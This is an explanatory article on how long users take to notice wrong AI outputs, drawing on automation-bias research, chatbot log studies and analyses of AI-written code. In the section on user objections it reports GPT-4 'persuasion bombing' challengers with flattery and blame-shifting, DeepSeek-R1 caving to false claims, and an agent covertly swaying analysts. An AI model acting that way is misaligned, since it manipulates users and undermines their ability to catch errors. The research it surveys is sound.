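# Detection delay: whether users notice wrong AI outputs before they cause harm

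## What detection delay is and how it is measured

Detection delay is the time between an AI system producing a wrong output and someone noticing that it is wrong. AI systems make mistakes when they draft letters, write code, read X-rays and answer medical questions. People notice some of these mistakes within seconds, because a program crashes or a sentence makes no sense. Other mistakes go unnoticed for years, and an unknown number are never noticed. Two systems that make mistakes equally often can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether anyone notices the mistakes in time.

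### One wrong dose, hour by hour

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI system drafts replies to patients' messages, and doctors read and sign them. One draft lists ten times the intended dose of a drug.

| Time | Event | What noticing now could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The system drafts the reply | The doctor corrects the draft |
| Monday, 9:02 | The doctor signs and sends it | The clinic phones the patient |
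| Monday, 20:00 | The patient takes the dose | The patient skips the next dose and seeks help |
| Tuesday, 6:00 | Symptoms appear | Doctors treat the right cause |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | A pharmacist compares the message with the prescription and sees the mistake | The clinic looks for similar errors |

The detection delay here is 50 hours. Harm began after 21. Write D for the detection delay and H for the time from the wrong output to the start of harm. The catch rate is the probability, among wrong outputs only, that D is shorter than H:

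catch rate = P(D < H | the output is wrong)

By this definition, the clinic missed its error. If the doctor had spotted the extra zero while reading the draft, D would have been at most two minutes. The formula excludes correct outputs, so the catch rate is separate from the error rate, and both are needed to work out how many errors get through.

The formula is slightly too generous. If the patient had looked at the packet at midnight and seen the mistake, D would have been 15 hours. That is still shorter than H, so the error would count as caught, even though the patient had already swallowed the tablet. Noticing an error helps only while someone can still undo the step or soften its effects. A stricter measure would replace H with the time of the last reversible step, which is 11 hours in the clinic example.

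Some errors are never noticed. The patient may recover, blame the illness and throw the message away. A single error that is never noticed makes the average delay infinite, so it is more useful to measure the share of errors people notice within an hour, a week or a year. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how this happens in organisations that monitor an AI system through a fixed set of measurements, such as error logs and quality scores. If a failure leaves every measurement in its normal range, the expected time to detection is infinite for as long as the set stays the same. The failure is discovered when someone adds a new measurement, reads the outputs directly or encounters the damage.

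A silent error is a wrong output that gives no sign of being wrong and triggers no alarm. The wrong dose is an example, because the clinic's mail log would record a successful delivery and a spelling checker would find nothing to correct. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures for which a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it. The wrong dose is the second kind, since the clinic could have installed software that compares the dose in a message with the prescription on file.

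The person who notices the mistake is often not the user. In the example, the doctor uses the system, the patient bears the harm and a pharmacist finds the mistake. A study that observed only the doctor would miss the discovery. The harm can also affect people who have no dealings with the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions harm to innocent bystanders as well as users, with outcomes ranging from false legal accusations to death.

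### Effort, feedback and test scores

How long an error goes unnoticed depends partly on verification effort, the time, money and knowledge it takes to check whether an output is right. Checking a dose takes a minute with the patient's record open, but checking a diagnosis can take nearly as much thought as making one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of doctors who work with AI, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that the effort of checking is why accurate models do not always make their users more accurate, though nobody has yet tested this directly.

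If nobody checks the output, people can notice an error only through its consequences. The feedback loop is how the person who relied on the output learns of those consequences. In the clinic it breaks easily, because the patient has to connect the symptoms with the tablet and then tell this clinic, not an emergency department across town. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that researchers can judge the outcome of a factual question at once, whereas the results of advice or planning may take days or weeks to appear.

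Developers usually publish benchmark accuracy, the share of questions or tasks in a fixed test set that a model gets right. Computing it doesn't involve observing users, so it doesn't measure the catch rate. A trial in Sánchez's review illustrates the gap between a model's performance and that of its users. OpenAI's GPT-4, working alone on written patient cases, reached a median score of 92%, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who could not scored 74%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores so little.

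### Automation bias and overreliance

Much of what psychologists know about how people miss machines' errors began in aviation. As flight computers took over navigation, fuel calculations and fault detection, pilots spent more time monitoring the computers. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised cockpits in flight scenarios where the automation sometimes failed. They used the term automation bias for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, it is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it.

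The bias produces two kinds of mistakes. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as the doctor did by signing the draft. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how much of this the machine causes. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always correct.

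The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments plainly contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Their catch rate for wrong instructions was therefore about one third, even though the correct answer was on the same screen.

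On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain the result, at least not in any simple way. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. People can do better overall with an automated aid and still miss errors that they would have caught without it.

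In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member, instructing students that they must verify what the aid told them, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive on the screen made no difference to either type of error. Compared with ordinary training, explaining the bias to students beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission. The students were playing a computer game with no lives at stake, so the exact rates mean little for airlines. However, Skitka reports that a parallel study also found the bias in two-person crews of trained pilots.

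Medical researchers found the same pattern. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in the treatment of infections, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients then received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Another study it cites, which is similar to the example of the clinic's wrong dose, found that false alerts in prescribing software raised the total number of prescribing errors.

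Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI system and for others as coming from a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both groups, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be the way people take advice when they are unsure. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, an article from October 2026, argues that fluent text makes the problem worse, because readers put less effort into thinking of an alternative when a recommendation is coherent. This common worry is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that had tested it directly.

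Overreliance is a broader term for accepting wrong AI outputs or relying on a system beyond what it can do. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, unlike trust, which is a feeling. A doctor who distrusts the system but signs the draft anyway because forty messages are waiting has overrelied on it. Automation bias, time pressure, and an employer that treats the system as an authority can all lead to overreliance. In 1997, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which corresponds to overreliance, from the opposite failure, disuse, in which people ignore a system that would have helped them.

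Researchers first measured reliance with a method they had developed for studying human advice. One person, the "judge", gives an answer, hears from an "advisor" and may then change the answer. Studies with an AI system as the advisor multiplied around 2020. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the method works less well for chatbots, because a user may ask many rounds of questions and keep only half a paragraph of the output. The method also stops at the moment the user accepts the advice, so it misses errors the user notices later. A doctor who signs off on the wrong dose and phones the patient an hour later to correct it has overrelied on the AI but still caught the error.

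### Four kinds of evidence

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing that an output was wrong and whether somebody noticed before it did harm. Hardly any data source provides both. Researchers use four kinds of evidence, and each biases the estimate differently.

In a planted-error experiment, researchers insert known errors into AI outputs and count how many of them people catch. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants three tasks to do with a chatbot: ranking 15 objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and collecting information for a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a false ranking, alter eleven facts in the article, include twenty false travel details, such as wrong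 admission prices, and defend the errors if anyone questioned them. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text.

The method's strength is that researchers know every error in advance. However, participants may suspect a test and read more carefully than they would at home, which raises the catch rate. Other features lower it. Liu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per task, and participants did not risk a ruined holiday in Copenhagen if they missed an error. Errors also tend to be far more common than in practice. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez criticises for this, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. The scoring is ambiguous as well, because a participant may leave a false admission price out of a trip plan either because they noticed the error or because the museum did not interest them. The experiment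 also ends with the session, so it can give a catch rate for those 15 minutes but cannot show how long the remaining errors would have lasted.

Chat logs record what people do when nobody is testing them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The remaining 21% is not a catch rate, because a user who spots a bad answer can close the window and look elsewhere without saying so. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so the log could not contain an objection to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share with no overt sign fell to 50%. The "failures" also include answers that missed what the user wanted without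 being false. The logs also leave out anything the user found out after the conversation ended.

Incident timelines are the only one of the four that routinely gives the delay as a length of time. An engineer or a court reconstructs when the error occurred and when it was discovered. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, did this for 22 failures in a personal-assistant system that ran around the clock, and found that they had stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu acknowledges that the collection leaves out failures that were still hidden when the study ended, and how long those lasted is unknown. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, makes the same point about engineers' bug reports, which contain mostly loud failures because those are what monitoring tools are set up to catch.

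Incident files can make detection look faster than it is because they omit errors that nobody notices. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and people notice 40 within a day, another 20 after a month, and the other 40 never. The file will hold 60 entries, and two thirds of them will show a delay of less than a day, although people noticed only 40% of all the errors that quickly. Public collections of incidents have the same defect. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, but all 36 had become public, so the figure does not measure the share of all errors that are silent.

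An audit avoids that problem. The auditors take every output over some period, get the correct answer for each from another source and count the errors, including those that nobody had noticed. Sánchez describes an audit of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before any independent evaluation. When researchers compared its warnings with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Staff had used the model routinely without recognising how badly it performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not work out an error rate from a single patient.

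Even this audit gives only part of a catch rate. It shows how often the software was wrong, but a doctor may have recognised sepsis in a patient the model missed, and checking that would mean going through the patient records one by one. Audits are both reliable and expensive because they need a correct answer for every case. A hospital eventually learns which of its patients had sepsis, but a chatbot operator seldom learns what dose a user took after asking about a drug.

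## Everyday conversations with chatbots

People ask chatbots for recipes, translations, cover letters and facts, and almost nobody audits the answers. Usually the only person who could notice a mistake is the one who asked, often because they didn't know the answer themselves. Much of the evidence on how these users react to mistakes comes from Potts and Sudhof's study of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations.

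The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats without their names. Potts and Sudhof first had three language models (two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) tag each conversation for features such as a factual error, a drift off topic or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to decide whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

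Potts and Sudhof call a failure visible if the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request, and invisible if the user did not. Of the failed conversations, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed, meaning that the user objected to one problem and let another pass. Out of 100 typical conversations, roughly 37 went well, 49 contained a failure that the user never mentioned, 8 contained one that the user objected to, and 6 contained both.

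"Invisible" describes only what the user did, so an invisible failure is not necessarily a silent error. If a chatbot answers an English question in Portuguese and the user closes the window, the failure counts as invisible even though the mistake is obvious.

### What users let pass

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, three of which are by far the most common. In the type called the confidence trap, the chatbot gives a wrong answer without hedging and the user accepts it. One user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT named Baltimore and cited the FBI. When the user asked for the number, it gave 348 homicides. The user then asked about Chicago, and ChatGPT gave 492. ChatGPT named Chicago only when the user asked again which city had the most homicides, and it never mentioned that this contradicted its first answer.

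The failure counts as invisible because the user didn't complain, but the user may have noticed it two questions later. Someone who asks about Chicago right after hearing about Baltimore probably suspects something, and by the end both figures were on the user's screen.

In a silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a competent answer to a question the user did not ask. Something close to this happened when a teacher asked ChatGPT for 75 words of directions for whoever was running the first meeting of a school's professional learning community, a group of teachers who work on their teaching together. ChatGPT gave generic advice (welcome the members, do an icebreaker, establish guidelines), ran over the word limit, and did not ask which grade or subject the group taught. None of the advice was false, so a teacher in a hurry could use it without finding out that one more question would have produced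 better advice.

The most common type is the walkaway, in which the conversation stops before the user gets what they came for. For example, someone asks how to recover a deleted spreadsheet, gets instructions for a program they don't own and never writes again. Potts and Sudhof consider this the hardest type to identify, because the only evidence is that the user didn't reply.

### Whether silent users had noticed

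The person with the deleted spreadsheet almost certainly knew the answer was useless but didn't react to it. Users reacted in 21% of failed conversations, so they noticed a problem in at least that share.

The longer conversations, where the invisible share is 50%, are a fairer test because these users wrote again and could have objected. But people may keep writing because something went wrong, in which case 50% is too low for chatbot users in general.

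Experiments also suggest that people hold back objections when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. Participants argued less with the supposed AI because they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

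These were disagreements about opinions, so they don't show how people treat a factual error. They do suggest that many silent users have doubts they don't bother to type. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI also argued less and ended up more persuaded by it, so users who drop a doubt may be more likely to accept the answer.

Other errors are discovered long after the chat ends, and someone other than the user may find them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, mentions *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in the book. A conversation that produced such a quotation would look successful in a chat log.

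### How far to trust the labels

AI models labelled the conversations, so the failure rate depends on what they counted as a failure. An earlier version of the study used a single model and a stricter definition, which counted a failure only when the user's goal went unmet. It found failures in 18% of WildChat conversations, compared with 63% in the revised version. The share of failures that were invisible hardly changed, so the claim that most failures draw no reaction is much more reliable than any claim about how often ChatGPT failed.

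Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between labellers with kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot but only 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error, so the labels are better evidence of how users behaved than of whether the answers were wrong.

For the earlier version, the two researchers each checked 100 conversations by hand and judged the labels good. However, they read each conversation with the model's analysis beside it, and they write that the model often caught problems they were prone to overlook. Automation bias tends to appear in this kind of arrangement. The check would have been more independent if a reader had marked the conversations before seeing the labels.

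Potts and Sudhof also have a commercial interest in a high estimate of unnoticed failures. Both work at Bigspin AI, which analyses conversations between users and AI systems to find hidden failures, according to TWiT's *Can your AI be failing silently*. But they have released their data and code, so anyone who distrusts the labels can redo them.

### Newer models

The ChatGPT of 2023 made many mistakes that later models do not make. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 prompts from single-message conversations and collected new answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The original replies had failed in 41.7% of cases, compared with under 10% for the newer models.

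Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies, so nobody could object to them. The rerun therefore cannot show whether people notice a larger or smaller share of newer models' mistakes.

The drop in failures is more informative. Even if users noticed none of the remaining failures, fewer than 10 conversations in 100 would contain an unnoticed failure, compared with up to 42 for the old replies. The true figure for the newer models may be somewhat higher than the labels suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 was judging a far less capable model when it labelled the 2023 replies, but in the rerun it judged its own replies and those of similar models, and it is likely to miss errors it would make itself.

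The kinds of failure changed as well. The old replies drifted off topic 74 times in the 2,000 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies never did. Sonnet answered without asking for a needed clarification in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5%, and gave more than the user had requested in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. The remaining failures may be harder to notice on average than the ones that disappeared, because an off-topic reply is easy to spot, while a reply built on a wrong guess about what the user meant can look fine.

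Even a low failure rate can produce many failures. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to a usage study that Potts and Sudhof cite. If one in a hundred got a failed answer, that would be 26 million failures a day.

### Which subjects draw complaints

Among the ten most common subjects in the sample, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users who tend to challenge the chatbot's answers, and to the ease of checking code, which often fails to run when it is wrong. Creative writing had the strongest association with silent mismatches, followed by user interface design. A user who asks for a melancholy poem and gets a gloomy one has no test that would reveal the mismatch.

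Questions of fact fell in between. They were associated with confident wrong answers, but also with conversations that partly recovered, perhaps because two conflicting figures are easy to compare, as they were for Baltimore and Chicago.

These associations compare how often a type of failure occurred in a subject with how often it would have occurred if subject and type were unrelated. This method can exaggerate small differences, and the contrasts are weaker in the plain percentages. The direction is still plausible, and it means that few complaints are weak evidence of good quality. An operator that counts complaints would conclude that its chatbot is worse at programming than at poetry, when programmers may just be better able to tell when it has failed.

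### Skilled and unskilled users

Potts and Sudhof (2026) asked in a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, whether people who are good at using chatbots get different results. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. For the main analysis, they removed about 6,000 that came from a viral template for image prompts and from what appears to be an automated chat group for a game. A language model then rated the user's skill in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high.

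| | Minimal skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failed conversations with no reaction from the user | 86% | 22% |
| Failed conversations with a visible failure only | 12% | 59% |
| Failed conversations with both kinds | 2% | 19% |
| All conversations with at least one failure the user let pass | 21% | 26% |

The most skilled users ran into failures far more often, partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. They also reacted to most of the failures, and their conversations were more likely to recover at least partly.

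According to the last row of the table, which is derived from the others, skilled users missed at least one failure in about 26% of all their conversations, slightly more than the 21% for unskilled users. Skilled users probably caught a larger share of failures, but they took on so much more difficult work that the number they missed was no lower. Someone who learns to question a chatbot and then uses it for harder tasks may be no safer than before.

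The link between skill and visible failures is also partly circular. The model rated users' skill from the same conversations that other models checked for user reactions, and passively accepting answers was the strongest sign of a low rating. Objecting to a wrong answer therefore makes a user look more skilled and also makes the failure visible.

Potts and Sudhof tried to isolate the effect of skill with a statistical model that controlled for conversation length, task difficulty, subject and the number of skilled behaviours. Skill still predicted visible failures. This removes some of the circularity, but they counted passive acceptance separately from the skilled behaviours, so this overlap remains. In the same analysis, failures on harder tasks were less likely to be visible, which fits the idea that users stop noticing errors when checking becomes difficult.

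### When the user objects

Challenging a chatbot helps only if its reply brings the user closer to the truth. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number as 244, perhaps because that count includes consultants who never challenged the model. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's suggestions.

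When a consultant first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 typically repeated it with more statistics in support. If the consultant persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, the replies used a wider mix of arguments and appeals, and sometimes shifted the blame. For example, one reply apologised for the confusion and then pointed out that the consultant had not supplied any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

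They worry that a consultant with a justified doubt could talk themselves out of it by checking with the model. The study shows how that might happen, but Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in or how many disputed answers were wrong, so there is no way to calculate a catch rate. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. His second point matters more, because a model defending a correct answer against a mistaken objection would produce much the same transcript, and in that case the user would be better off giving in.

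Other models have behaved differently. Inc. Russia reports on a University of Arizona study that showed seven models their own earlier replies endorsing false statements and asked them to reconsider. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, corrected every error, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. The falsehoods were simple, such as the claim that coffee stunts growth, whereas a business recommendation is much more open to argument.

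The same study also found the opposite problem. As the researchers argued more insistently for false statements, the share that one model, DeepSeek-R1, endorsed rose from 1% to 22.2%, although some of its replies may have been sarcastic. A chatbot may therefore defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one, so users cannot judge whether an answer is correct by whether the chatbot sticks to it when challenged.

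People are also poor judges of how much a model has influenced them. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 50 professional analysts evaluate a farm advice programme with the help of an AI agent. The analysts made four choices about method, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence, yet 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Neither option was wrong, so the experiment did not test whether the analysts could catch errors. But it suggests that users who adopt a chatbot's mistaken view may later defend it as their own, which would leave them little reason to check it.

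The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat window. The user who asked about Chicago did something easier and asked ChatGPT for a second figure that could contradict the first. That worked because ChatGPT had the Chicago number right. If it had been wrong about both cities, only another source could have exposed the mistake.

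## Program code written with AI

Programmers have several checks in place before they start, many of them automatic, whereas the user who doubted ChatGPT's murder figures had to think of one. This helps explain why users complained more about bad code than about bad poems. A coding error can still last anywhere from a few seconds to many years, depending on which checks can detect it.

### One function, five stages

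Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant for a function that looks up a customer's orders in a database. The assistant writes this in Python, a common programming language:

```python
def orders_for(name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function builds a command in SQL, the language of most databases, by pasting the customer's name between single quotation marks. For the name Smith, the database returns Smith's orders. But if a stranger types `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the apostrophe after the x ends the quotation early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. It looks for orders where the customer is x or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the stranger gets every order in the table. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the command and the name to the database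 separately, so nothing in the name can act as a command.

| Stage | Typical delay | What happens to the function |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or interpreter | Seconds | It accepts the code, which follows the rules of the language |
| Automated tests | Minutes | Smith and Jones get the right orders, so the tests pass |
| Review by a colleague | Days | A reviewer who knows the pattern rejects it, but one who only checks that lookups work approves it |
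| Failure in use | Weeks | A customer named O'Brien gets an error message |
| Exploitation | Months or years | A stranger copies the whole table |

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Python's interpreter makes a similar but looser check. Neither has information about who should see which orders. Tests run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, so they cover only those inputs. If the developer had included O'Brien among the test names, the apostrophe would have broken the command and the test would have failed within minutes.

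O'Brien's complaint is the developer's last good chance to find the security hole before an attacker does. The developer can easily miss that chance by deleting the apostrophe from O'Brien's record, which stops the error message but leaves the function unchanged. An attacker who finds the hole has no reason to report it, so the owner may not learn of it until long after the harm began.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar error in Data Formulator, an open-source tool from Microsoft. GitHub's assistant Copilot added code that pasted a user-supplied table name straight into an SQL command. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

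Security holes can go unnoticed for much longer. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes one that lasted 21 years. One setting required users to prove their identity with a certificate. Another was supposed to delay that check but turned it off instead, and the program accepted the combination without a warning. People wrote that code long before AI assistants existed, and no AI-written code is old enough to show whether its flaws can go unnoticed for as long.

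Security holes can also remain open long after someone notices them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in vulnerability research, gives figures for software in general. In a sample of 1,417 security advisories, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team was faster, especially when a report named an AI system as the finder. It fixed those holes in a median of 16 to 26 days. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the reported holes.

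Attackers can move faster than that. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of security holes that attackers are known to have used. Among holes listed within 90 days of their public record, the median time between the record and the listing was two to five days. That figure excludes holes that attackers took longer to exploit, but the risk of fast attacks is why people who find a hole usually report it privately first.

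### How long defects stay in public projects

Public software projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can follow a defect from the day it entered the code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues tracked defects from 302,579 changes, or commits, that carried the signature of one of five AI assistants: Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The commits came from 6,299 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

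For each commit, the researchers checked the files before and after the change with static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. They attributed a warning to the AI assistant if it appeared only after the change and on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same problem in the project's latest version.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and together they introduced 484,366 problems. Most of these (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but may never cause a wrong result. Another 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the code.

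| Time since the problem entered | Problems traced | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The nearly flat percentages suggest that most problems that disappear do so within weeks, and that the rest tend to stay. If developers removed problems at a steady pace, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. This is only a plausible reading, because the four groups come from different periods and partly from different projects.

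The 22.7% does not measure the share of errors that people missed, because a developer may know about an unused variable and not care. A problem also counts as gone if someone deleted the whole file for an unrelated reason, even if nobody noticed the problem. Two of the researchers checked 99 flagged problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. The 22.7% also combines all three types of problem, so it gives little information about how long the dangerous ones last.

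Individual cases are more informative about delay. In ArchiveBox, a program that saves web pages, Claude wrote code that silently discarded any error that occurred while loading a file. The project fixed it within hours, after comments from an automated reviewer. An unused variable in another project lasted one day. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and a maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. A similar mistake by Devin in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, lasted 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, so it can wait forever for a reply. The request was still in its project when the researchers checked in 2026.

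The Intel and Firecrawl errors needn't have taken weeks to find. Undefined names, all of them in Python code, made up 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness problems. Python looks up a name only when it runs the line containing it, so the error doesn't appear until somebody uses that feature. A compiler for a stricter language, such as Java or Rust, would have rejected such code in seconds.

Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of human-written code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares how often developers reverted, or undid, AI and human commits. They reverted commits by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human commits in the same projects, but those by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. AI commits came just before a bug fix in the same file less often than chance would predict.

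This is evidence against the idea that AI code is generally worse. It is weaker evidence about hidden errors, because reverts, like chatbot users' complaints, reflect only mistakes that somebody noticed. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (September 2026) still lists the effect of AI-written code across successive releases as an open research question.

### How closely developers read AI code

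The best measurements of how developers check AI code come from a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

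Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, according to screen recordings labelled at intervals of about ten seconds. The code they submitted to colleagues was of similar quality with and without AI, and they spent a similar amount of time on corrections after the colleagues' review. This is consistent with the developers removing most of the AI's extra errors before submitting the code. However, the researchers did not count errors, and a developer may reject a suggestion because it is clumsy rather than wrong, so the trial did not measure what share of the AI's errors the developers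 caught.

These reviewers were also close to ideal, because they knew their projects well and had strict colleagues. Other studies that Liu and colleagues cite found that developers in large companies accepted 22 to 30% of suggestions, and one found that developers kept 52% after review. The range is wide partly, no doubt, because developers reject more suggestions from a tool that offers one at every pause than from a tool that answers requests.

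The developers believed they had worked faster, but their estimate was off by almost 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work themselves. A manager who asks a team how much time it spends checking AI code, or whether the checking is worthwhile, may get an equally mistaken answer.

METR (2026) has since published an update on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore a poor guide to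 current tools, but the update has no new figures for how much AI code developers reject or how long they spend reviewing it.

Some participants now ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which is a different kind of supervision from reading suggestions one by one. The amount of code has also grown. In an experimental compiler project at Anthropic, Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Someone reading 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 156 working days to read them all.

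### Security and overconfidence

Early research on AI-written code focused on security. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot tasks in which dangerous mistakes are easy to make, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Such overconfidence can delay detection, because developers who think their code is secure have less reason to check it again.

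Both experiments tested models that are now obsolete. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) examines code that newer systems wrote for SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests. Meta's Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, produced vulnerable code for 131 of these tasks. The paper identifies only three vulnerable cases from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from 2026. These figures are counts rather than rates, but the 40% from 2021 clearly no longer describes current models.

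Current models still make mistakes when they fix security problems. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four Claude models corrected code that a security scanner had flagged, and 15 to 22% of the corrections triggered at least one new warning. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than the older Sonnet 4.6. A warning doesn't always mean an attacker could exploit the code, but a developer who sees the original warning disappear should run the scan again before assuming the code is safe.

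### Proofs that cover every input

Tests can miss errors because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A 20-letter name has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, even if it contains only lower-case letters. Fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes, tries more inputs than a person could, but still only a tiny fraction of them.

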